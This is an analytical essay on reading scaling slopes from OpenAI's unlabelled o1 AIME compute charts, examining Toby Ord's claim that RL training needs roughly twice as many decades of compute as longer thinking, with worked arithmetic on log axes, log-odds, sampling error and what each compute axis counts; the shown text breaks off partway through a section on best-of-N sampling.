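# Reading scaling slopes off OpenAI's unlabelled o1 compute charts

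## The two o1 charts and the claim drawn from them

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI announced it on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which included a figure with two charts. One plots o1's score on a mathematics contest against the computation used to train it. The other plots the same score against the computation used to answer the questions. Scores rise with computation in both charts, but neither horizontal axis has numbers.

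People outside the company have still drawn substantial conclusions from the figure, partly because AI developers publish few such curves. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded that extra training of the kind used for o1 needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation as extra thinking does to produce the same improvement. If he is right, developers and their customers will pay for much of the coming progress each time they run a model, whereas earlier progress came mostly from spending on training.

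### How o1 works and how OpenAI scored it

Developers build a model like o1 in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. A later stage uses reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes the model attempting difficult problems and receiving feedback on its solutions. Some procedure scores the answers, and the training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can do the scoring, by comparing a contest answer with the key or running a program's tests.

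In o1, RL mostly shapes the model's working, called the chain of thought. OpenAI reports that RL taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. The chain of thought consists of reasoning tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and their number is the usual measure of how long a model has thought. Each token takes computation to generate, so longer thinking takes more computation.

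A developer can use computation, or "compute", at two stages. Train-time compute is used to train the model, while test-time compute, or inference compute, is what the finished model uses to answer a question.

The contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI chose it because the best models already scored too high on two older sets of mathematics problems for those results to distinguish them. The measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single submitted answer to each. On the 2024 exams o1 averaged 74%, or 11.1 questions out of 15. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this kind of training, averaged 12% in the body of the post and 9.3% in the appendix table. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

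The post also reports two higher scores for o1. It reached 83% with 64 attempts at each problem and a vote among the answers, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a separate scoring function that OpenAI had trained. Both methods use far more test-time compute than a single attempt, but the individual attempts don't have to be longer. "More test-time compute" could therefore mean a longer chain of thought or more chains, and the interpretation of the second chart depends on which is meant.

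### The figure of 12 September 2024

The figure contains two scatter plots of "o1 AIME accuracy", one during training (the training panel, on the left) and one at test time (the test-time panel, on the right). Both show pass@1 accuracy on the vertical axis, with legible percentages, and compute on the horizontal axis, which is marked "log scale". OpenAI's caption reads, "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". OpenAI repeats this claim in the main text, where it equates train-time compute with "more reinforcement learning" and test-time compute with more time spent thinking.

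Each centimetre along a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed amount as on an ordinary axis, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A tenfold step is called a decade, or an order of magnitude. When the dots on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis fall along a straight line, each decade of compute adds about the same number of percentage points, and that number is the slope of the line.

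Charts like this make the trend they show look better than it is. Ord made that point nine months before his October essay, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), with the o1 figure as his first example. The dots rise steadily, but compute has to grow exponentially to sustain that rise. He also noted the missing numbers. He asked whether o1 did any better than brute force, in which an ordinary model tries a problem repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. He guessed that it did, but thought OpenAI had released too little data for anyone to tell.

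OpenAI left out at least four things that a reader would want before comparing the panels:

- The units. Compute might mean arithmetic operations, hours of processor time, tokens or money. Epoch AI, which reproduces the training panel in its own analysis, notes that nobody outside knows how OpenAI measures training compute for its reasoning models. The two axes need not be on anything like the same scale, either. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought them "likely wildly different", since a company can put tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into training and stay in business.
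- The range. OpenAI gives no first or last value for either axis, and it does not mention in the text whether the dots cover a tenfold increase or a thousandfold one.
- The thinking budget behind the training panel. Each dot on the left is presumably a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training. To score a checkpoint OpenAI had to let it think for some length of time, and that length may or may not have been the same for all of them.
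- The way thinking time varied in the test-time panel. OpenAI could have cut the chain of thought short at different points, instructed the model to be brief or thorough, or used some setting of its own.

The post contains a clue to the third of these. OpenAI writes that it evaluated o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it specifies otherwise. That remark comes after the figure and introduces the benchmark results, so it may not apply to the charts. If it does, the last dot in the training panel should sit near o1's reported 74%, if that dot stands for the finished model. Ord reads it at about 66%. Either the dot is a checkpoint from before the end of training, or OpenAI gave the checkpoints less test-time compute than it gave the model in the results table. The test-time panel doesn't match the table either, since it climbs to roughly 80% on Ord's reading. These are readings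 by eye, so noise could explain a gap of a few points, but it is less likely to explain the eight-point gap in the training panel.

The axis label helps a little with the fourth omission. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI uses "consensus" for the results of voting among 64 attempts and pass@1 for single attempts. The test-time panel is labelled pass@1, which suggests that the extra compute went into longer chains of thought rather than voting. Outsiders had no easy way to test this on o1. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, noted in *OpenAI o1 results* that OpenAI could have let developers choose how much compute o1 spent on thinking, but had fixed the amount. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model.

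### Ord's claim

Ord published his reading on 20 October 2025. He argues that, even without numbers on the compute axes, one can see that both panels cover almost exactly two decades of compute, a factor of 100. The dots in each panel lie close to a straight line, which he takes to be the middle stretch of a longer S-shaped curve. Over those two decades, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% in the training panel and from roughly 20% to 80% in the test-time panel, so the training slope is about half the test-time slope. The compute axes are logarithmic, so RL needs about twice as many decades of compute as longer thinking does for the same gain.

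This two-to-one ratio is a ratio of exponents, so the multiplier on RL training is the square of the multiplier on thinking for the same improvement. If an improvement takes 3 times as much thinking, getting it through RL takes about 10 times as much training, and if it takes 10 times as much thinking, RL needs 100 times as much training. Ord's larger forecasts, of 10,000-fold and million-fold increases in RL compute, come from extending this relationship.

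The comparison matters because a company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Ord estimates that RL added roughly 1% to the total training cost of the first reasoning models, but that if their best results depend on 30 times as much inference compute, running them at that level costs 30 times as much. He adds that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than they did on training them.

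Thinking times have grown since o1. In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, Noam Brown (2026) of OpenAI writes that a ChatGPT query without reasoning used to cost less than a penny. He says o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and a later model, which achieved a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for hours. He presents this as an opportunity, with plenty of room to increase inference compute further, and asks his audience what they would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

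Even if the two-to-one ratio is exactly right, RL can still be the cheaper way to improve a model. Suppose a developer has spent R on RL and expects to spend D on running the model over its lifetime. On Ord's ratio, ten times the RL gives the same improvement as about 3.2 times the thinking. Scaling up RL would add 9R in costs, while the longer thinking would add about 2.2D, assuming that running costs rise in proportion to the length of the thinking. RL is therefore cheaper as long as R is below roughly a quarter of D, and R was far below that when RL was around 1% of the training cost. Ord agrees that RL had been good value up to the time he wrote, but he worries about what happens once spending on it has grown to the size of pre-training.

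Ord defended the distinction between one-off and recurring costs in the comments under *How well does RL scale*, the copy of his essay on LessWrong. Running costs grow with the time a model stays in service, the number of its users and how much each of them uses it, so a company cannot recover them by finding more customers. To recover the cost of 100 times as much inference on each query, it would need customers willing to pay 100 times the price. One commenter found this plausible, arguing that if RL makes longer thinking productive, models will take on longer and more valuable tasks, and people will pay accordingly. Ord doubted this for consumers, many of whom pay about a dollar a day, but was less sure about industrial uses such as coding. They disagreed about what the market would pay, but both took the slopes as given.

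### The version with numbers on it

In the October essay, the factor of 100 was based only on how the axes looked. A month later, Ord added a second version of OpenAI's figure in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper based on the essay. This version has major tick marks and relative numbers along the compute axes, which show how many times more compute one dot represents than another. According to Ord, the numbers confirm that both panels cover two decades, a factor of 100.

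The source of the labelled figure is unclear. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but his reference list has two OpenAI entries for that year, which are the April announcement of the models o3 and o4-mini (2025a) and the August announcement of GPT-5 (2025b). He includes the letter when he cites these entries for other charts. The citation under the labelled figure has no letter, and neither entry is an obvious match.

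The most likely source is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). Most of the paper concerns programming contests, but the caption of its second figure attributes better performance in competition mathematics to additional RL training and additional test-time compute, which are the two halves of the o1 figure. The text beside it presents this as a finding from o1's development. The byline is "OpenAI", which would explain the form of Ord's citation. This is probably the paper he used, but he does not name it, and neither the caption nor the surrounding text gives a factor of 100 or any other number for the axes. The confirmation of the two-decade range therefore rests on the figure as Ord reproduces it.

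It evidently made him more confident. In October he wrote that the o1 chart "almost certainly" showed a climb from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference, and in the November paper he dropped the qualifier. He also narrowed his complaint about OpenAI's secrecy, from the removal of all numbers to the removal of all absolute numbers. The labels supply the range, which was one of the four things missing in 2024. But the scale is relative, so it has no units, and it doesn't show how long each checkpoint had to think or how OpenAI varied the thinking time.

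## What can be measured on a log axis without numbers

Ord's argument compares two slopes, and measuring a slope takes less information than locating a point. Suppose the dots in a panel lie along a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. The line then has the equation

accuracy = a + b · log10(C)

where C is the compute, b is the slope in percentage points per decade, and a is the accuracy on the line when C equals one unit. Take a line with a = 50 and b = 20, and switch to a unit a thousand times smaller. Every value of C becomes 1,000 times as large, so every value of log10(C) goes up by 3. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, so a has to fall by 3 × 20, to −10. (No model scores −10%. One of the new, tiny units is just far to the left of any dot.) The slope is still 20 points per decade.

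Multiplying every C by a constant k changes a to a − b · log10(k) and doesn't change b. The missing unit therefore doesn't prevent a reader from measuring the slope, as long as the possible units are fixed multiples of one another.

Reducing the compute a model needs by a constant factor has the same effect on the chart as changing the unit. If every result takes a third of the compute, the line moves left by log10(3), about half an order of magnitude, and stays just as steep. In his Forethought essay, Ord distinguishes such shifts from changes in slope. He estimates from a different chart that the step from pre-release o1 to the regular version was mostly a shift, by a factor of about 3. He doesn't rate shifts highly when the compute required grows exponentially, and would rather see a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs. The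 standard algorithm, minimax, searches through possible moves and replies. Alpha-beta pruning refines it by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which halves the exponent in the compute required and so doubles the slope.

The same algebra undermines part of Ord's explanation of the o1 chart. Ord writes that RL's poor scaling fits with how little it learns from each unit of compute, less than a ten-thousandth of the information that pre-training receives. But a constant ten-thousandfold handicap would move the RL line four decades to the right without changing its slope. The handicap would have to grow during training to flatten the line. When a commenter raised this, Ord agreed that the explanation didn't have quite the right shape, though he thought it might account for part of the effect. His slope measurements don't depend on the explanation.

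To find the slope b, a reader has to measure how many points the dots rise per pixel and multiply this by the number of pixels in a decade. A bare axis doesn't show how long a decade is. If the dots rise 0.1 points per pixel, b is 20 points per decade when a decade is 200 pixels long, and 30 when it is 300 pixels long.

### Measuring a decade from its tick marks

Plotting software usually adds small tick marks to a logarithmic axis at 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9 times each power of ten. These minor ticks bunch up towards the right-hand end of each decade, because going from 1 to 2 doubles the value while going from 8 to 9 raises it by only an eighth. In every decade, the tick for 2 is log10(2) = 0.301 of the way along, the tick for 3 is at 0.477, 4 is at 0.602, 5 is at 0.699 and 9 is at 0.954.

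In an invented example, three neighbouring ticks on a logarithmic axis are at pixels 212, 302 and 355. The gaps are 90 and 53 pixels, a ratio of 1.70. The gap from 1 to 2 is 0.301 of a decade and the gap from 2 to 3 is 0.176, a ratio of 1.71. For ticks at 2, 3 and 4 the ratio is 1.41, and it is smaller further along. The ticks must therefore be 1, 2 and 3, or 10, 20 and 30, and the decade length is the same either way. The distance from 1 to 3 is 143 pixels, or 0.477 of a decade, so a full decade is 143 / 0.477 = 300 pixels long.

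If the dots on this axis run from pixel 230 to pixel 800, they cover 570 pixels. At 300 pixels per decade, that is 1.9 decades, a factor of about 80. If accuracy rises from 30% to 68% over that distance, the slope is 38 / 1.9 = 20 points per decade. A one-pixel error in the 143-pixel measurement would change the slope by less than 1%.

Evenly spaced ticks would be much less useful, because their spacing wouldn't show the factor each interval represents. Five equal intervals could be five decades (a factor of 100,000) or five doublings (a factor of 32).

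OpenAI's original figure seems to have unevenly spaced ticks. At least one reader who discussed it online was puzzled by them, and Ord could hardly have counted "almost exactly" two decades in October 2025 on an axis with no marks. The figure probably lacks major ticks, the ones at 1, 10 and 100, since Ord mentions them as an addition in the labelled version.

The axis could still be measured if the major ticks were missing. The marks would run from 2 to 9, skip 10, and resume at 20. The gap from 9 to 20 is log10(20/9) = 0.347 of a decade, and a reader who mistook it for the step from 1 to 2 would make the decade 15% too long. It is safer to measure from the start of one group of ticks to the start of the next, which is exactly one decade with or without the major ticks. A reader who made the 15% mistake in both panels would still get the right ratio between their slopes, because the error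 would cancel.

### Two distortions that change a slope

Changing the unit of compute leaves the slope unchanged because it multiplies every value by the same number, but plotting a power of compute changes the slope. Suppose the horizontal axis shows the number of training steps, and the model's answers get longer during training, so that compute grows as the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute is then a tenfold increase in steps. If accuracy rises by 15 points per decade of compute, it rises by 30 points per decade of steps. If the axis shows compute C raised to the power p, a slope of b per decade of compute becomes b / p, and in this example p is one half.

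This distortion is hard to detect because the line stays straight. If it affected only one of the panels, it could also create a false two-to-one ratio or hide a real one. OpenAI labels both axes "compute", which makes this somewhat less likely, but it doesn't define the word.

Measuring compute in GPU-hours can distort a scaling slope, because GPU-hours include time when processors sit idle. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used this unit for RL training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that training reached about the same final accuracy sooner when it was organised to reduce idle time. GPU-hours are proportional to arithmetic operations only if the idle share stays constant. If that share rises as the model's answers get longer, hours increase faster than operations, and the slope per decade of hours is shallower than the slope per decade of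 operations.

Adding a fixed amount of compute to every value also changes the slope. If accuracy rises by 33 points as RL compute goes from 1 to 100 units, the slope is 16.5 points per decade. If every value also includes 10 units from an earlier stage of training, the axis runs from 11 to 110, which is one decade, and the slope doubles to 33 points per decade. A developer might instead include pre-training, which could add 1,000 units. The axis would then run from 1,001 to 1,100, about 0.04 of a decade, and the apparent slope would be about 800 points per decade.

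Adding a constant to compute bends the line, whereas raising compute to a power keeps it straight. With 10 extra units, the first half of the gain, as RL compute goes from 1 to 10, takes up only 0.26 of a decade on the new axis, and the second half, from 10 to 100, takes up 0.74. The dots would climb steeply and then level off. OpenAI's dots lie close to a straight line. The much simpler explanation is that the axes include no large constant. The alternative is that the underlying curve happens to bend the other way by the right amount.

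### The slopes in OpenAI's figure

By Ord's readings, accuracy in the test-time panel rises from 20% to 80% over two decades (two tenfold increases) of compute, or 30 points per decade. In the training panel, it rises from 33% to 66% over two decades, or 16.5 points per decade. The training slope is 0.55 times the test-time slope.

Ord calls the training slope "almost exactly half" of the inference slope, which is slightly lower than the ratio his own rounded endpoints imply. Perhaps he compared lines drawn through all the dots. The small difference matters because the ratio goes into an exponent. At a ratio of 0.55, ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to 66 times as much RL compute, instead of 100 times at 0.5.

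The lower figure may be more accurate. If each straight line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, as Ord assumes, the curve is steepest around 50% and flatter towards 0% and 100%. The test-time panel runs from 20% to 80%, so it includes more of the flatter parts than the training panel does. Comparing the panels in percentage points would therefore make training look a little better than it should.

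Log-odds correct for this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, which moves the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1 and so multiplies them by 16. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy from 33% to 66%, which moves the odds from roughly 1 to 2 to roughly 2 to 1 and so multiplies them by about 4. Since 16 is 4 squared, log-odds rise about half as much with RL compute as with test-time compute. More precisely, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 1.37 in the training panel and 2.77 in the test-time panel, a ratio of 0.49.

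The dots don't show which measure is better, because between 20% and 80% the simplest S-curve, the logistic, stays within 2 percentage points of a straight line, and nobody can read the dots much more accurately than that.

Evidence from elsewhere does favour some kind of S-curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their own RL runs because it gave more stable results than the power laws that researchers use for pre-training. In their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve that they fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. Their equation is

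pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

where R0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. A change of unit alters Cmid and leaves B alone, just as it altered a and left b alone in the straight line.

If R0 is 0% and A is 100%, the equation simplifies to odds = (C / Cmid)^B, which is a straight line in log-odds. B would then be about 0.30 for o1's training panel and 0.60 for its test-time panel. So the 0.49 assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and the ceiling in particular may be wrong. The best training recipe in the study had a ceiling of 61% on the validation problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

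If the floor isn't 0% or the ceiling isn't 100%, the calculation replaces the ordinary odds with the score's distance above the floor divided by its distance below the ceiling. The floors and ceilings in the table are invented because OpenAI has published neither for o1.

| Measure of the gain over two decades | Training panel | Test-time panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 33 | 60 | 0.55 |
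| Log-odds, floor 0% and ceiling 100% | 1.37 | 2.77 | 0.49 |
| Same, but with a floor of 10% in both panels | 1.57 | 3.33 | 0.47 |
| Same, but with a ceiling of 90% in both panels | 1.56 | 3.33 | 0.47 |
| Same, but with a ceiling of 80% in the training panel only | 1.90 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

A floor or ceiling that applies to both panels hardly matters. A ceiling on training alone matters a good deal, and it is plausible, because RL with a fixed limit on thinking time might well level off below 100%. But the 0.69 would then not be a good sign for RL, because it would mean that training was quickly approaching a limit of 80%.

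### How much error the ratio can absorb

Misreading the dots matters less. If each of the four endpoints is off by about 2 points, independently of the others, the rises of 33 and 60 are each off by about 2.8 points, and the ratio of 0.55 moves by about 0.05. It would reach 0.45 or 0.66 only if all four errors shifted it in the same direction.

Miscounting the decades would be more serious, but only if the error differed between the panels. If both panels covered three decades instead of two, both slopes would be a third lower and the ratio would still be 0.55. If the training panel covered three and the test-time panel two, the ratio would be 0.37. If the training panel covered only one, the ratio would be 1.1, and RL would scale slightly better than thinking. Ord's ratio therefore depends on the two ranges being equal, and the tick marks are the best evidence for that in the original figure.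 The labelled version he later reproduced also supports it.

The small number of AIME problems also makes the ratio of the training rise to the test-time rise uncertain. AIME has two versions each year and OpenAI refers to the 2024 exams in the plural, so each dot probably represents a score on 30 problems rather than 15. In that case, the 33-point rise in the training panel means about 10 more problems solved, and the 60-point rise in the test-time panel means 18 more. If RL had led to two more problems being solved, the ratio would have been 0.67, and with two fewer it would have been 0.44.

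Part of this error is luck, since the model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. OpenAI can average this out by running each problem many times. It evidently ran each problem more than once for the headline result, an average of 11.1 out of 15, because a single attempt at each problem would give a whole-number score. Whether it ran as many attempts for every dot in the figure is unknown.

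The choice of problems is a separate source of error, which repeated attempts do not reduce. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of 30 problems has a standard error of up to 9 points, so another 30 similar problems could easily have produced 41% or 59%. Khatri and colleagues measured their curves on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. The same formula gives a standard error of less than 2 points for their sample.

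Nine points is far more than the error in reading the chart, but it doesn't translate directly into an error in the slope. OpenAI presumably scored all the dots on the same problems. If the 2024 contests were unusually easy, every dot is too high by a similar amount and the slope hardly changes. The slope is wrong only if the problems have an unusual spread of difficulty. For example, if few problems were of middling difficulty, the curve would have a flat stretch in the middle. This error partly cancels out of the ratio because both panels use the same problems, but only to the extent that training and thinking make those problems solvable in the same order. Outsiders can't check the order because OpenAI published only overall percentages, not results for each problem.

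### Why a straight line means exponential cost

Rearranging the equation for the line shows what it implies about cost:

C = 10^((accuracy − a) / b)

The compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. At 30 points per decade, each additional point takes 8% more compute, and a gain of ten points takes 2.2 times as much. At 16.5 points per decade, each additional point takes 15% more, ten points take 4 times as much, and twenty points take 16 times as much. ARC Prize reads the test-time panel the same way.

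Much of Ord's Forethought essay is about how easily readers overlook the effect of a logarithmic scale. Most logarithmic charts have that scale on the vertical axis. In the well-known chart of Moore's law, for example, exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip appears as a straight line and looks more modest than it is. What Ord calls a log-x chart has the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, so it compresses the costs instead. His example is o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and spent about $3,000 on a task that an untrained person would do for $3. The dots for the two models don't look very far apart on the chart.

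Brute force also typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains in performance. Ord compares o1's chart with the results in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where Bradley Brown and colleagues had language models attempt each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best solution. Those curves are also usually close to straight between about 20% and 80%. The straight line in the test-time panel is therefore no evidence that o1 uses its extra compute cleverly, though a steeper line than brute force produces on the same problems would be. Ord wants developers to plot brute force and human performance alongside their models so that readers can compare them.

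### What the slopes leave out

Nobody can work out from either slope how much compute OpenAI used, because multiplying every compute value by a constant leaves b unchanged. The forum commenter who thought the panels' scales "wildly different" guessed that, to stay commercially viable, a company needs to keep the compute spent thinking on each query perhaps eight orders of magnitude below its training compute. Shifting one axis by eight orders of magnitude would not change either slope or their ratio.

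The ratio of the slopes shows how proportional increases in training and thinking compute compare. At a ratio of 0.55, increasing RL compute by 1% improves accuracy about as much as increasing thinking compute by 0.55%. Comparing one extra operation of training with one extra operation of thinking would also require knowing how much compute each already uses.

If RL took 100 million times as much compute as a single answer, as the commenter guesses, adding 1% to the RL would take as much compute as adding 1% to the thinking behind 100 million answers. If every operation costs the same, the extra RL becomes the cheaper choice once the model has answered about 180 million questions. If the ratio were one million, the break-even point would be about 1.8 million questions, but OpenAI's two charts would look the same.

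## What each compute axis probably counts

Ord's ratio compares RL with longer thinking, so it requires the left axis to measure RL compute and the right axis to measure thinking compute. OpenAI's labels, "train-time compute" and "test-time compute", are broader, because training includes pre-training and a developer can use test-time compute for many short attempts instead of one long one.

### RL alone, or all of training

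Epoch AI argues that OpenAI plots RL compute alone. Its evidence is a similar chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3, on which the earliest version of o1 has a ten-thousandth of the finished o3's compute and still scores about 25% on the AIME. If the axis showed total compute, including pre-training, a model trained on so little would probably do very badly on the AIME. Even GPT-4o, which went through a full pre-training, scored only 9% to 12% on the 2024 exams.

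The intermediate dots would be just as odd. Pre-training comes first, so a model that has used 1% of its final total hasn't finished pre-training or begun RL. To produce such a chart, OpenAI would have had to run RL on many versions of o1 whose pre-training was far from complete. The same argument applies to the original o1 figure, but it is weaker there because the figure spans two orders of magnitude rather than four. The first dot in the training panel would be a model with 1% of the final model's total compute and a score of 33%, about three times GPT-4o's.

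Alternatively, every dot might include the same complete pre-training plus a varying amount of RL, but a constant that large would put the dots close together. If RL grows tenfold, from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, the total grows only 1.09 times. A hundredfold rise in the total would require RL to reach at least 99 times pre-training compute. Nobody was spending on that scale in 2024. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on its RL stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

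OpenAI's own wording supports the same reading. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes increasing "the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) compute". Ahmed El-Kishky, one of o1's developers, told an OpenAI audience in October 2024 that performance improves with compute "during this RL training", much as it does in pre-training. OpenAI's o3 announcement (2025) describes "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL". The left axis therefore very likely leaves out pre-training, though it is less clear what OpenAI includes in RL.

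### What RL compute includes

RL uses compute to generate answers and to train on them. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with benchmark scores close to o1's, Epoch AI reports an estimate of about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10^23 operations in the RL stage, or about 20% of its pre-training compute.

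If a model trains on every token it generates, including generation raises the count from 6 operations to 8. All the dots move right by the same distance, so the slope stays the same unless the share of generation grows during the run. Suppose a developer uses every answer at the start but discards three out of four by the end, because the model now solves most of the problems every time and has nothing to learn from them. Each token of useful training then takes 6 + 2 = 8 operations at the start and 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 at the end. An axis that covers two decades without generation covers 2.24 decades with it, and the slope is 11% lower.

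Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, is harder to account for. Developers often use it before RL, and it can produce much of a model's reasoning ability. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated only about 460 million tokens in its RL stage, which took less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the figure was less than 1%. Both models have impressive benchmark scores, but Epoch AI points out that both had first learned from worked examples, many of them written by other reasoning models. Both could therefore already reason when RL began, and their RL compute doesn't include the compute used to produce that ability.

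Something similar may be true of o1. The first dot in its training panel is at about 33%, more than 20 points above GPT-4o. If RL alone had produced that gap at the panel's slope of 16.5 points per decade, it would have taken about 1.3 further decades of RL compute to the left of the first dot. But supervised fine-tuning and the first checkpoint's thinking time could also have contributed to the gap.

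Failed experiments also use compute. When someone at the OpenAI talk asked about directions that hadn't worked, a speaker said there were "probably hundreds of failures". Epoch AI notes that developing a reasoning model could take far more compute than its main training run if developers must run many experiments in parallel to find which problems and scoring methods work. If experiments always use, say, five times as much compute as the final run, leaving them out doesn't change the slope, but every forecast of RL's total compute will be one sixth of what it should be.

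OpenAI has never stated whether the axis includes answer generation, supervised fine-tuning or failed runs. Most developers would probably include generation and leave out failed runs, but this is a guess about ordinary practice.

### One training run or several

OpenAI also hasn't said whether the dots in the left panel are checkpoints from one run or the end points of several. A single run seems more likely, because OpenAI describes the panel as showing o1's accuracy "during training", and El-Kishky said that one can "just continue training with RL" and see fairly consistent improvement. OpenAI has also extended a finished run at least once. It made o1-ioi, a version of o1 for a programming contest called the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), by resuming RL from the o1 checkpoint with an emphasis on hard programming problems.

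The difference matters because a developer chooses a run's settings, such as how much each update changes the model and which problems it practises on, for a planned amount of compute. If OpenAI chose them for the whole run, the early checkpoints are probably worse than a short run with its own settings would have been. If such a short run would have scored 40% instead of the 33% at the first dot, the slope would be 13 points per decade instead of 16.5, and its ratio to the test-time slope would be 0.43 instead of 0.55. But OpenAI might have planned a short run and kept going because the score was still rising. If a run planned for the full length would have reached 75% instead of 66%, the slope would be 21 points per decade and the ratio 0.70. Someone deciding how much to spend on the next model needs the slope across well-planned runs, which the panel may not show.

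Separate runs would cause a different problem, because developers improve their methods between runs. If the runs with more compute also used better methods, the slope would overstate the gains from compute. The effect could be large. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, cites a chart by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Those experiments used far less compute than o1's training, as the reply acknowledges, but they show that the slope depends on the recipe, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's.

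### Three ways to spend test-time compute

A developer can let the model write one longer chain of thought, have it write many separate chains and submit the most common answer (majority voting), or have it write N chains and use a scoring procedure to choose one answer (best-of-N selection). For the last two methods, compute rises in proportion to the number of chains, so going from 1 chain to 100 spans two factors of ten on the axis.

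The test-time panel's pass@1 label does not rule out generating several answers per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* defines pass@1 as the probability of completing a task "on the first attempt". That excludes scoring that gives a model credit if any of its N answers is right. But a system that writes 100 chains, chooses one and submits only that is still scored on a single attempt. Majority voting also fits the definition, although OpenAI's results table lists it separately.

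The same table provides better evidence against voting than the label does. On the 2024 AIME, voting among 64 samples raised o1 from 74.4% to 83.3%. A 64-fold increase is 1.8 decades, so voting added about 5 points per decade, compared with 30 in the test-time panel. o1 had little room left to improve, but o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released first, rose only from 44.6% to 56.7%, about 7 points per decade. GPT-4o gained about 2 points per decade from a starting point of 9.3%. Voting therefore can't have produced a climb from 20% to 80% over two decades.

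Best-of-N selection with OpenAI's learned scoring function also gained much less per tenfold increase in compute than the panel shows. Selecting from 1,000 samples raised o1's score from 74% to 93%, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. This is weaker evidence, because the last few problems in a contest are the hardest and a method that starts at 74% has no room to gain 30 points. In log-odds, which adjust for the limited room, selection still gained less than half as much per tenfold increase as the panel shows.

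### A curve without a dial

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has proposed two different explanations of the panel. In his September 2024 post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them, and that OpenAI drew the curve by varying the number of candidates. He based this partly on o1's high price and partly on the chart itself, which seemed to him to require a setting that OpenAI could adjust. He also reported that an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which counts against his guess.

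By December he was arguing that no dial was necessary. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* describes how OpenAI could have drawn the curve from ordinary single chains. The model would answer each problem many times, and the answers would vary in length. OpenAI would then group the answers into bins by token count and plot the accuracy of each bin from shortest to longest. Each problem would need enough answers in every bin. Otherwise hard problems, which tend to get longer answers, would be overrepresented in the longer bins and lower their accuracy.

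The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI could set how much o1 thought. At the October talk, one of its researchers said that the amount of thinking was "up to the model" for now, and that users might be able to set it later. But the phrase "maximal test-time compute setting" in OpenAI's original post implies that the company had some control. OpenAI at least had answers of very different lengths that it could sort. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions to each olympiad problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

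If OpenAI did use bins, the slope of the test-time panel compares answers that happened to be long with answers that happened to be short, whereas Ord needs the effect of making the model think longer. A developer who pays for more thinking makes the model continue when it would have stopped, and the extra tokens may help less than the bins suggest. The two-to-one ratio would then overstate the benefit of longer thinking.

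### How best-of-N sampling draws the same line

A simple model shows why brute force, too, tends to produce a nearly straight line from 20% to 80%. Take a test of 100 questions in order of difficulty, and suppose that the chance of solving question r in one attempt is

p(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(r − m)))

where m is the question that the model solves half the time and k sets how quickly the chance falls as the questions get harder. The model makes N independent attempts at each question, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of solving question r is then 1 − (1 − p(r))^N.

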